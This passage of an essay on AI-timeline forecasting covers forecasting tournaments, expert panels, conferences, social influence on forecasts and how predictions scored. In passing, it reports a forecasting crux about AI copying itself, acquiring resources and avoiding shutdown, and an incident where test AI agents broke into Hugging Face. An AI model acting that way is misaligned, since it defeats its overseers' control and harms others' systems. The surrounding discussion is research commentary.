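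Different starting points could also keep the groups apart. If two people agree on how strong every argument is, each argument multiplies both people's odds by the same amount. Odds that started a factor of eight apart will still be a factor of eight apart after both people have heard all the arguments. So a failure to converge doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly.

However, the other group's forecast is also evidence. If a superforecaster at 0.38% considered the experts as reliable as her own group, she could take the geometric mean of the two groups' odds and move to about 1.1%. The superforecasters' median stayed far below that, so most of them must have trusted the experts much less than they trusted themselves, or been reporting their own impressions instead of their all-things-considered views. The experts seem to have treated the superforecasters the same way.

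Each group had a good reason to discount the other. Superforecasters could point out that people choose to work on existential risk because they already believe in it, and experts could point out that superforecasters had earned their records on short-range questions about politics and economics. People who know about selection effects can use them to dismiss anyone who disagrees, unless they also ask how they came to be in their own group.

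*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when the outcome would come too late to embarrass them. In support, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

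The first of these findings could arise without bias, because someone could sincerely believe that the danger from AI will stay low for years and then rise quickly. The second looks more like selection neglect. Someone whose friends are mostly worried about AI may forget how unusual those friends are. But the experts in the digital minds survey erred in the other direction, underestimating the probability that their own group gave to the outcome.

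### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the organisers tried again with fewer people and closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes this as an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

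Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
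| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned participants initially put the odds of catastrophe about 330 times as high as the sceptics did, and still about 210 times as high at the end. Persuasion may not explain even this modest convergence. Many participants said that their updates had nothing to do with the project's arguments. The organisers had also picked people for their extreme views, and extreme answers tend to be less extreme when people answer the same question again.

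For AI timelines, the most useful result is the 405-year gap in the table between the two groups' dates for when AI would take over from humans as the main influence on events. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly surpass people at most valuable cognitive work this century, but some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. If our forecaster argues with a sceptic about "when AI arrives", they may agree about when AI will surpass people at cognitive work and not notice that they are arguing about when it will take over.

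The groups also started from different historical comparisons. The sceptics relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones often die out. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the project's summary attributes this to the fact that people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen and can't just cite the record, as people who predict continuity can.

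Another commenter thinks the result counts heavily against the concerned group, because their arguments failed to convince people with good forecasting records who had little to lose by changing their minds. This argument has some merit, but the sceptics failed to convince the experts too. Superforecasters also earned their records on one- or two-year questions, where assuming slow change is a good habit, and that habit may mislead them about a technology that is changing quickly.

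### Questions that would change their minds

Much of the project went into finding cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change people's views of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave the finding only about a 1% chance.

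Conservation of expected evidence explains why such strong evidence was expected to change the forecasts so little. If the sceptics forecast 0.1% today and have a 1% chance of moving to 1%, they should drop to about 0.09% in the other 99% of cases. They therefore expected their forecast to barely change. The best cruxes in the project had similarly small effects. One of the strongest was expected to close only 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap by 2030.

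Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This can be sensible, since a respected colleague who updates has probably seen relevant evidence. But if everyone in a group is watching the others, the group may ignore good evidence because nobody wants to update first, or its members may all update after one or two people do, which would be an information cascade.

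### A panel whose members answer separately

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the AGI forecasts from spring 2026 described earlier, answer individually and aren't asked to persuade anyone. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, and its organisers sought out prominent experts whom policymakers would likely consult.

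In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked its members how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated the question. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

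| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" as the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The gap between the two groups' averages fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, although nobody had asked them to discuss it.

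Some people's forecasts moved by more than one level in nine months, even though the averages hardly changed. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one, or roughly 40 people against 29. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly a quarter of the time. The rise in the averages is stronger evidence of a real shift, since it also counts the smaller changes.

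The repeated question was about AI's impact by 2040, so we have to compare different studies to see how AGI timelines changed. At the end of the XPT in 2022, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters thought AGI was 80% likely to come this century, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 if it did. Although the two groups of superforecasters were not the same people, this looks like a large move towards earlier dates, especially because LEAP's milestone is much harder to reach than "advanced AI".

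The order of the groups also reversed. AI experts in the XPT expected advanced AI to arrive 14 years earlier than the superforecasters did, but experts in LEAP expected AGI three years later than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' shift can explain some of this reversal. The rest may come from how the experts were chosen. The XPT recruited partly through networks concerned about existential risk, while LEAP looked for people a government might consult. Comparisons between experts and superforecasters are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the organisers found the experts.

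### Events and arguments

The three projects suggest that events influence these forecasters more than arguments do. Months of debate barely changed their views of AI risk, while nine months of AI progress changed what LEAP's members expected by 2040. On 8 May, during the eighth wave, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take people about three hours. The record when the survey opened was an hour and a half. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views, whereas theoretical arguments mostly had not.

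This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of events from the effect of arguments, though. The XPT's participants most clearly failed to persuade each other about extinction by 2100, while LEAP's repeated question was about impact by 2040, which recent progress bears on more directly. LEAP's members also read the news and talk to colleagues between surveys, so they may have heard new arguments too. And someone who learns that AI can now do three-hour tasks still needs an argument to get from there to a date for AGI. To separate the two effects, LEAP could send a random half of its members a summary of recent results and the other half the best arguments about what such results mean, then compare how much each half's forecasts changed.

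The XPT did not produce large updates, which suggests that arguments alone don't move people easily. Our forecaster changed her timeline by ten years in two days, so something about her situation was different. She may have been easier to persuade. The XPT's experts had often held their views for years, and one participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, whereas our forecaster went to the retreat to learn. She could also ask follow-up questions immediately instead of waiting a week for an anonymous participant to reply.

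Other differences are less reassuring. In the mixed teams, superforecasters met people who disagreed with them, and the organisers had recorded everyone's forecast before discussion began. Participants had to put their reasons in writing, where others could check them, and gained nothing by being agreeable. At the retreat, nearly everyone agreed with each other, and nobody had written anything down. Of the situations in these projects, hers was most like the stage of the XPT when superforecasters worked in their own teams and talked only to people like themselves.

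The Forecasting Research Institute has suggested that participants in a future collaboration might spend time together in person. If they converged there after failing to do so in writing, the organisers would still need to find out whether meeting had helped them understand each other's evidence or only made disagreement more awkward.

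## First-hand accounts from AI gatherings and communities

People have described several real gatherings much like our forecaster's retreat. Their accounts record who came, what people heard and how they gave their forecasts. But none of the organisers seems to have published attendees' timelines from both before and after, so the accounts can't show how much anyone's timelines changed.

### A timelines retreat for students

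In 2022 the effective altruism group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran a weekend retreat on AI timelines. Nine undergraduates and three graduate students from four universities attended. All were already interested in AI safety, and most planned to work in the field. After debates and presentations, they spent most of Saturday writing reports, alone or in teams, on how AI would develop. Most of them forecast AGI in under 15 years.

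According to the organisers, a new DeepMind paper had heavily influenced these forecasts. It described Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato was real evidence, because a single model might have failed at such a mixture of tasks. But 12 forecasts that rely on one paper are much less informative than 12 independent ones. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth fewer than two independent ones by the formula given earlier.

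The organisers noticed the selection effect, writing that long timelines were under-represented and that they would have liked machine-learning experts to argue the sceptical case. One commenter complained that there had been no postdocs, professors or industry researchers, and argued that people who build AI systems for real use have longer timelines because they run into strange failures that nobody publishes. That may have been true of many engineers in 2022, but people who build AI also see successes that nobody has published yet.

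Another commenter warned that a clever new idea about how to build AGI could be dangerous to spread, and advised asking knowledgeable people before raising one at a retreat. If guests follow that advice, some of the best arguments for short timelines never come up, which biases the discussion toward longer timelines.

The organisers devoted Sunday to "positive peer pressure" to apply for AI safety jobs or start projects. This pressure came too late to influence Saturday's reports, and it concerned careers rather than timelines. It could still affect later updates, because a student who has changed her plans in the belief that AGI is near has a motive to keep believing it.

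The students gave the weekend an average of 9.1 when asked if they would recommend it, and said they had a clearer picture of AI timelines. But without forecasts from Friday evening, we can't tell whether they already expected AGI within 15 years when they arrived.

### Pins on a board

The Curve is an annual conference in Berkeley for AI company staff, safety researchers, policymakers and journalists. In 2025 the organisers put up boards where attendees could pin their forecasts. One board had the same ten-level scale of technological importance that LEAP had used a few months earlier. Most of the dozens of pins were around level 10, which means a change as large as the rise of the human species. A handful were at level 9, and one was at level 8.

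An attendee who wrote about the conference assumed a lone dissenter had placed the pin at level 8. The man who had set up the board then explained that he had put one pin each at levels 8, 9 and 10 to show people how to use it, wrongly expecting some attendees to go lower. So nobody at the conference had chosen level 8 or below. LEAP's experts and superforecasters had both averaged below 8 that summer. LEAP asked only about AI's importance by 2040, which probably explains some of the gap, but two levels is a lot on a scale where nine months of AI progress moved those averages by less than half a level.

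Selection is the most obvious explanation, since few people would spend a weekend discussing a technology they consider ordinary. But people with more modest expectations also seem to have attended. Several sessions, on subjects such as jobs, privacy and economic growth, were based on the assumption that AI would change little else. Perhaps the people in those sessions didn't vote, or saw where the other pins were and didn't want to stand out.

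Pins on a second board, about how the future would unfold, formed visible clusters. Attendees could see every earlier answer before placing their own pins, so an information cascade was possible. The starter pins on that board showed the real views of the organiser and a few others, so their opinions were the first on display. Starter pins don't seem to have been decisive on the first board, where the one at level 8 attracted no others. If attendees had put their answers in a box on slips of paper, the organisers would know how much those answers clustered before people saw each other's.

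### The mood in 2026

*What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes the next conference, held that October. Pariser found it chatty and warm on the surface, with "a strong, dark current of fear and dread" underneath. One panel opened with a scenario in which AI agents write most of the code at AI companies in early 2027, run most of the experiments by the middle of the year and set the research agenda by the end. Most people he spoke to seemed to accept this scenario, and thought it would begin in three to six months unless something changed.

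Another panel assumed that companies would deploy clearly superhuman AI by the third quarter of 2027. The panellists didn't present this assumption as evidence, but an attendee who hears several discussions that start from 2027 may come home feeling that many people have argued for that date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, did forecast that a minimal form of superintelligence was perhaps 5 to 10 years away, and argued that it would need no extraordinary breakthrough. Pariser adds that many attendees had shorter timelines.

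Much of the conference took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule encourages company staff to speak frankly, so visitors may learn things they couldn't learn elsewhere, but it also makes independent sources harder to count. For example, Pariser quotes an unnamed lab employee who compared the moment to December 2019, just before Covid spread, and says the employee wasn't the only one to make that comparison. A reader can't tell whether several people thought of it independently or picked it up from one of them.

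Some of the fear was a response to events. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One lab leader said the incident had substantially increased his concern about losing control of AI. The incident is new evidence about how hard AI is to control, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Someone who came home frightened might easily have also treated it as evidence that AGI is near.

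Pariser warns that he saw only a small part of the conference and that his own interests shaped what he noticed. Nobody counted how many attendees accepted the 2027 scenario, and we don't know what they believed before they came.

### Living among people who work on AI

People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area may be among AI researchers for years, whereas a conference lasts only a few days. *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes billboards with the message "stop hiring humans" and driverless cars weaving around cyclists. A resident sees both every day. The cars are evidence that one difficult technology works, but the billboards would be there whether or not the products worked as advertised.

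*The Seeker's Game*, a collection of vignettes based on interviews in Berkeley in February 2023, shows how belonging to the AI safety community can discourage dissent. One young researcher avoids asking questions that might sound stupid, because he came to find mentors and fears they would dismiss him. Another finds it hard to ask whether the movement does any good, because most of his friends and colleagues belong to it. A third, newly arrived, feels he has finally come home. The interviews weren't about timelines, and the interviewer chose some of the stories because they were surprising. But someone who is afraid to ask a basic question about a forecast may end up repeating it without understanding it.

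No survey seems to have compared the AI timelines of Bay Area residents with those of similar people elsewhere. Such a survey would be hard to interpret, because people with short timelines have more reason to move there, and newcomers who dislike the atmosphere often leave. Researchers would need to survey people before they moved and again a year or two later, including those who had gone home.

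### Surveys and simulations at events

A few organisers have tried to measure opinions at an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an anonymous survey that researchers gave at Harvard in March 2026, before and after a talk and debate about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They matched both sets of answers for 89 people. After the event, the median attendee gave a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Matching answers this way would have helped at the UCLA retreat, but the Harvard survey asked about danger instead of dates and had no comparison group of people who had wanted to attend and couldn't.

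*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* comes from a gathering whose organisers circulated memos beforehand. A critic worried that the memos and the agenda had influenced the answers. One organiser replied that many attendees had probably thought about the questions long before the gathering and answered them before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. The organiser conceded that the effect was real and that the data to rule it out were incomplete. Comparing early with late responses would give some idea of its size.

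Simulation exercises go further by having people act out a fast timeline. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon with about a dozen people playing roles such as the US president. Adler played a rogue AI. The exercise assumed that AI would develop as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Players can learn a lot about how governments might respond, but the exercise doesn't test whether the assumed pace is right. Acting out a fast timeline for an afternoon may still make it easier to imagine, and so make it feel more probable.

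### Do incentives favour early dates?

People in the AI safety community have argued about these influences for years. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, called short AI timelines a scam. She meant that social and financial pressures were pushing forecasts earlier, mostly without anyone being deliberately dishonest.

Her first argument was about money, since researchers who promise results soon can raise funds more easily. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union later made the project one of its largest research programmes, but the ten years passed without a simulated human brain. Her second argument was about rivalry, because fear that someone else will build AGI first justifies spending and secrecy. Her third was about critics. When the psychologist Gary Marcus said that the leading methods couldn't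 reason, several AI researchers answered that he had offered no alternative. If critics of one route to AGI must propose another, every acceptable criticism suggests that AGI is coming.

Scott Alexander replied that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. He argued that such incentives would exist whether AGI was near or far, so finding them shouldn't change our forecast. He also said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, not businesses. Taylor answered that she couldn't honestly have written the opposite essay, and that courts let each side make its own case.

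Other commenters largely argued the opposite, saying that long timelines were the respectable view among AI researchers, many of whom feared losing credibility and funding if the hype collapsed again. Several of the field's most famous figures had publicly said AGI was far away. One of the researchers Taylor had quoted against Marcus said she had taken him out of context, and that he was more sceptical about AGI than Marcus.

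Alexander was right that a list of incentives can't show which way forecasts err, but incentives affect how much weight to put on what people say. If researchers would lose funding by admitting to long timelines, for instance, their silence is weak evidence of what they believe. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would show whether the pressure is stronger in one direction.

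### How newcomers meet the arguments

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with the group Samotsvety, argued in 2023 that a small, clever community had spent years developing arguments for concern about AI, while no comparable community had put the same effort into arguments against. He was writing mainly about the danger from AI, but his argument also applies to timelines. One of his colleagues compared the result to religious apologetics, where believers have an answer to every common objection because they are the only ones working on it full-time.

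Sempere pointed out what this does to newcomers, who each arrive with their own objection and meet someone who has already thought about it. Suppose ten newcomers each bring a different objection to short timelines, and each objection has a 20% chance of being sound. Each newcomer may reasonably give way, because his own objection is probably wrong. But the chance that at least one of the ten is sound is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The newcomers never pool their objections, so none of them finds this out. (How much this matters depends on the objection, since a sound one might delay AGI by only a year or two.)

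He was also suspicious of how often people became more worried about AI after moving to the Bay Area. Taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to accept unusual beliefs, true or false. He had seen this at a summer camp where he worked, although another instructor said the camp had since tried to correct it.

The same suspicions would apply to an unpopular theory that turned out to be right. Sempere acknowledged that he might have made himself impossible to persuade by argument, and suggested watching whose predictions about AI came true instead. He still put the chance that dangerously capable AI would be feasible by 2070 at about 40%.

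### Deference and late dates

Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that information cascades were a serious problem, but thought they had made timelines in his community too long. He offered two pieces of evidence, both of them weak by his own account. When he polled readers of one of his posts, the dates based on their own impressions were notably earlier than those in their all-things-considered views, so deferring to others was making their timelines longer. And people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet because they thought their reasons might help someone build it.

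The person he was arguing with feared a cascade toward shorter timelines instead. Hardly anyone had publicly defended a median under 20 years, so people who held one might just be copying each other. Both could be right, since people in Kokotajlo's circle could have been copying each other's early dates while the wider community copied the later ones in Cotra's report.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that all the stated timelines in the community came from about ten people. In a survey that October, 91 users of two online forums named the people they deferred to on timelines, and the most common answers included Cotra and the respondents themselves. One respondent later wrote that they had probably been too eager to claim an independent view, when they had picked up much of it from a group they spent time around. People can therefore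 sincerely report a forecast as their own impression when it is largely other people's.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that bad forecasts had determined how a large amount of money was spent. He wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had told him to expect funding decisions based roughly on Cotra's view, which put the median around 2050. That others at the foundation discussed earlier dates mattered little to him if they couldn't direct grants. He asked insiders to correct him if he was wrong.

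Several people disagreed. One thought that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines or greater danger than Yudkowsky described. Another had helped with a report that predicted faster progress than Bio Anchors and came out two months after ChatGPT. The report's basic model had existed since at least December 2021, so the foundation had not simply followed the shift in popular opinion. Outsiders' spending forecasts had also been less accurate than that of Bio Anchors, which predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025. Superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

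Yudkowsky's most interesting evidence was the foundation's contest for essays challenging its views. By his account, all the prize money went to essays arguing for longer timelines or less danger. The judges may simply have received better essays on that side, but a group that wants criticism can still end up rewarding only the criticism it finds comfortable.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a much less social explanation for the late date. Cotra expected the computing power available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Most of the error came from algorithms, the input she had researched least. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, then lowered its estimate because she thought progress on such a narrow task would be unusually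 fast.

In a comment on that review, one reader suggested that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast before she chose her inputs. If she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted another input until the date looked respectable again. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithms had existed, which left little room to adjust that figure. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update had changed several other inputs, so she could have adjusted those instead. In that update, she shortened her median to 2040 and attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events. But she made it before ChatGPT, when short timelines were much less fashionable than they later became.

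These explanations are hard to tell apart, because when a model's inputs are uncertain, either honest error or social pressure could have shifted the result. Kokotajlo put his own numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that people choose inputs to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo thought using the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* agrees with Yudkowsky about the method, and argues that the hard part was estimating how much computing power AGI needs and that Cotra's estimate was badly wrong.

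### Forecasters who changed their minds together

Well-known forecasters have often shifted their AGI timelines in the same direction at about the same time. One forecaster charted the timelines of people who had published at least two dated forecasts of roughly comparable kinds of AGI. In 2023 and 2024, most of them shifted to earlier dates. During 2025, Kokotajlo, his colleagues Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all shifted to later dates, and only Benjamin Todd shifted to an earlier one. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast chose an earlier date.

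The 2025 changes are evidence against the idea that being around AI people always shortens timelines. Many of these forecasters spend their working lives with others who expect AGI soon, and they still moved their forecasts later when progress fell short of their expectations. But people can also influence each other towards later dates.

The sample is too small to show much by itself. If seven forecasters each changed their forecasts in a random direction, they would split six to one or more unevenly about one time in eight. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic worked together, so it may be fairer to count them as one. That makes the split four to one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time. The chart also leaves out anyone who saw no reason to change, and people are less likely to publish a forecast that hasn't moved.

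Some forecasters did name the evidence behind their 2026 updates. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at this AI safety organisation raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, because AI had succeeded on very large software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check. The researcher also made a testable near-term prediction that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on reasonably difficult tasks of this kind that take people years or even decades. But the researcher described these probabilities as unstable on reflection, which leaves room for colleagues to influence them.

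LEAP's superforecasters also raised their expectations for AI between summer 2025 and spring 2026. They answered separately and mostly came from outside the field, which suggests that insiders changed their views largely in response to shared evidence.

The person who made the chart gave an example of the other influence. They remarked that a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next update, then took the history of other people's updates as a reason to update immediately. This can be sensible, since those people may have noticed something important. But if those people were also responding to each other's updates, the same evidence gets counted again with each update.

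The medians can also make people look more like a herd than their full forecasts would. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Two forecasts that wide would overlap almost completely even if their medians were three years apart.

The order in which people changed their forecasts could help separate the effect of shared evidence from that of social influence. If evidence is responsible, people who don't know each other should change their forecasts soon after the same result comes out. Social influence would instead tend to make people change theirs after their friends do, even when nothing new has happened. The chart rounds every forecast to one of four dates, so it can't show which changes came first.

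## How insiders' and outsiders' forecasts turned out

On questions about AI progress since 2022 that now have answers, insiders have mostly forecast more accurately than detached forecasters. Nearly everyone expected too little progress, and outsiders tended to expect the least. This is evidence against the idea that time spent among AI people mainly distorts forecasts, but the questions cover only a few years of fast progress, and none of them is about when AGI will arrive.

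### The first answers from the persuasion tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT, the 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other, had answers. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

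| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

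The experts gave every result a higher probability than the superforecasters did, though they also thought these results unlikely. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the likelihood ratio would be about 65 in the experts' favor. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so treating them as separate wins for the experts would be correlation neglect. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3.

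The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only on AI. We would expect this if people enter a field partly because they are optimistic about it. Two climate questions and a handful of climate experts can't establish that, but they suggest another explanation for the experts' better record on AI. The AI experts may have expected fast progress, as specialists often do, and progress in AI happened to be fast.

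Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

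Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100, so the Institute couldn't use it to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, as it had hoped to do. But most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so the comparison could have missed a link between accuracy about AI and views about its risks.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

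Todd compared forecasts from several groups with AI's actual progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. By his reckoning, when a leader predicted something within six months, a good estimate would have been six to 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
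|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
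| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Todd's forecast for the benchmark was higher than most, but models still passed that forecast a year early. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected models to solve 55% of the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

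Todd also scores his own formal forecasts, of which three were within his stated range and two were much too low. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the conclusion that everyone underestimated AI suits him. But he counts his own misses and says his revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

He also explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or AI would return to its older, slower trend, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, and those forecasts were too slow. Splitting the difference was reasonable given his uncertainty, and it would have made his forecasts too fast if progress had slowed. So a forecaster can reason well and still miss badly on several questions at once, all in the same direction.

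The forecasts were more accurate about the wider economy. Todd and most others had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none.

How company leaders rank depends on how one scores predictions that come true late. Todd allows for some delay. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned scorecard on the website AI Forecast Ledger, counts a missed deadline as a miss. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and found only one correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the mathematics Olympiad. The misses include Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions is a very small sample, and the site's compilers look for the loudest ones, which are probably bolder than those leaders usually make.

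One important insider forecast, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, is still unresolved. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher who tried to define the prediction precisely enough to score gave it about a 6% chance. Redwood's staff also know the field well, so this was a disagreement between insiders.

### A Millennium Prize problem decades early

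AI researchers had the largest miss. In the December 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences forecast when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports a median forecast of about 2054.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams, a philosopher, says the computer-checked proof appears to have solved the problem, while Todd expects formal validation to take perhaps several years. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model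 Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which, like Navier–Stokes, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

Other groups had expected the breakthrough sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040, though the question also counted substantial help with a solution. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 users of the forecasting platform gave a median of December 2035 under stricter conditions, which required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

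Todd himself had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. He credits only a few people with predicting the breakthrough, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

The researchers whose median forecast was 2054 were insiders in the ordinary sense, since they build and study AI for a living, but they still forecast very slow progress. Most of them work on narrower problems than general AI, and few had thought much about timelines when the survey team asked a year earlier. An outsider who followed results on hard maths benchmarks may have been better placed to forecast this than an AI researcher who worked on something else.

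An early solution counts against a forecast less than the 28-year gap suggests. Suppose a researcher thought AI was equally likely to solve such a problem in any given year, if it hadn't already, and had a median 30 years away. She would still have given about a 4% chance to a solution within the first 21 months. Someone with a median 10 years away would have given about 11%. The early solution therefore favours the shorter forecast by a ratio of about 3, similar to the four XPT questions treated as a single piece of evidence. The Riemann proof adds only a little more evidence, because both results came from the same rapid improvement in AI.

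### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a useful test of forecasts by people deeply immersed in the subject. It describes the single course of events they thought most likely, with dates and numbers. Todd points out that these dates are earlier than their median estimates would be.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A note added in July raised the figure to about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) put it at 70–90%.

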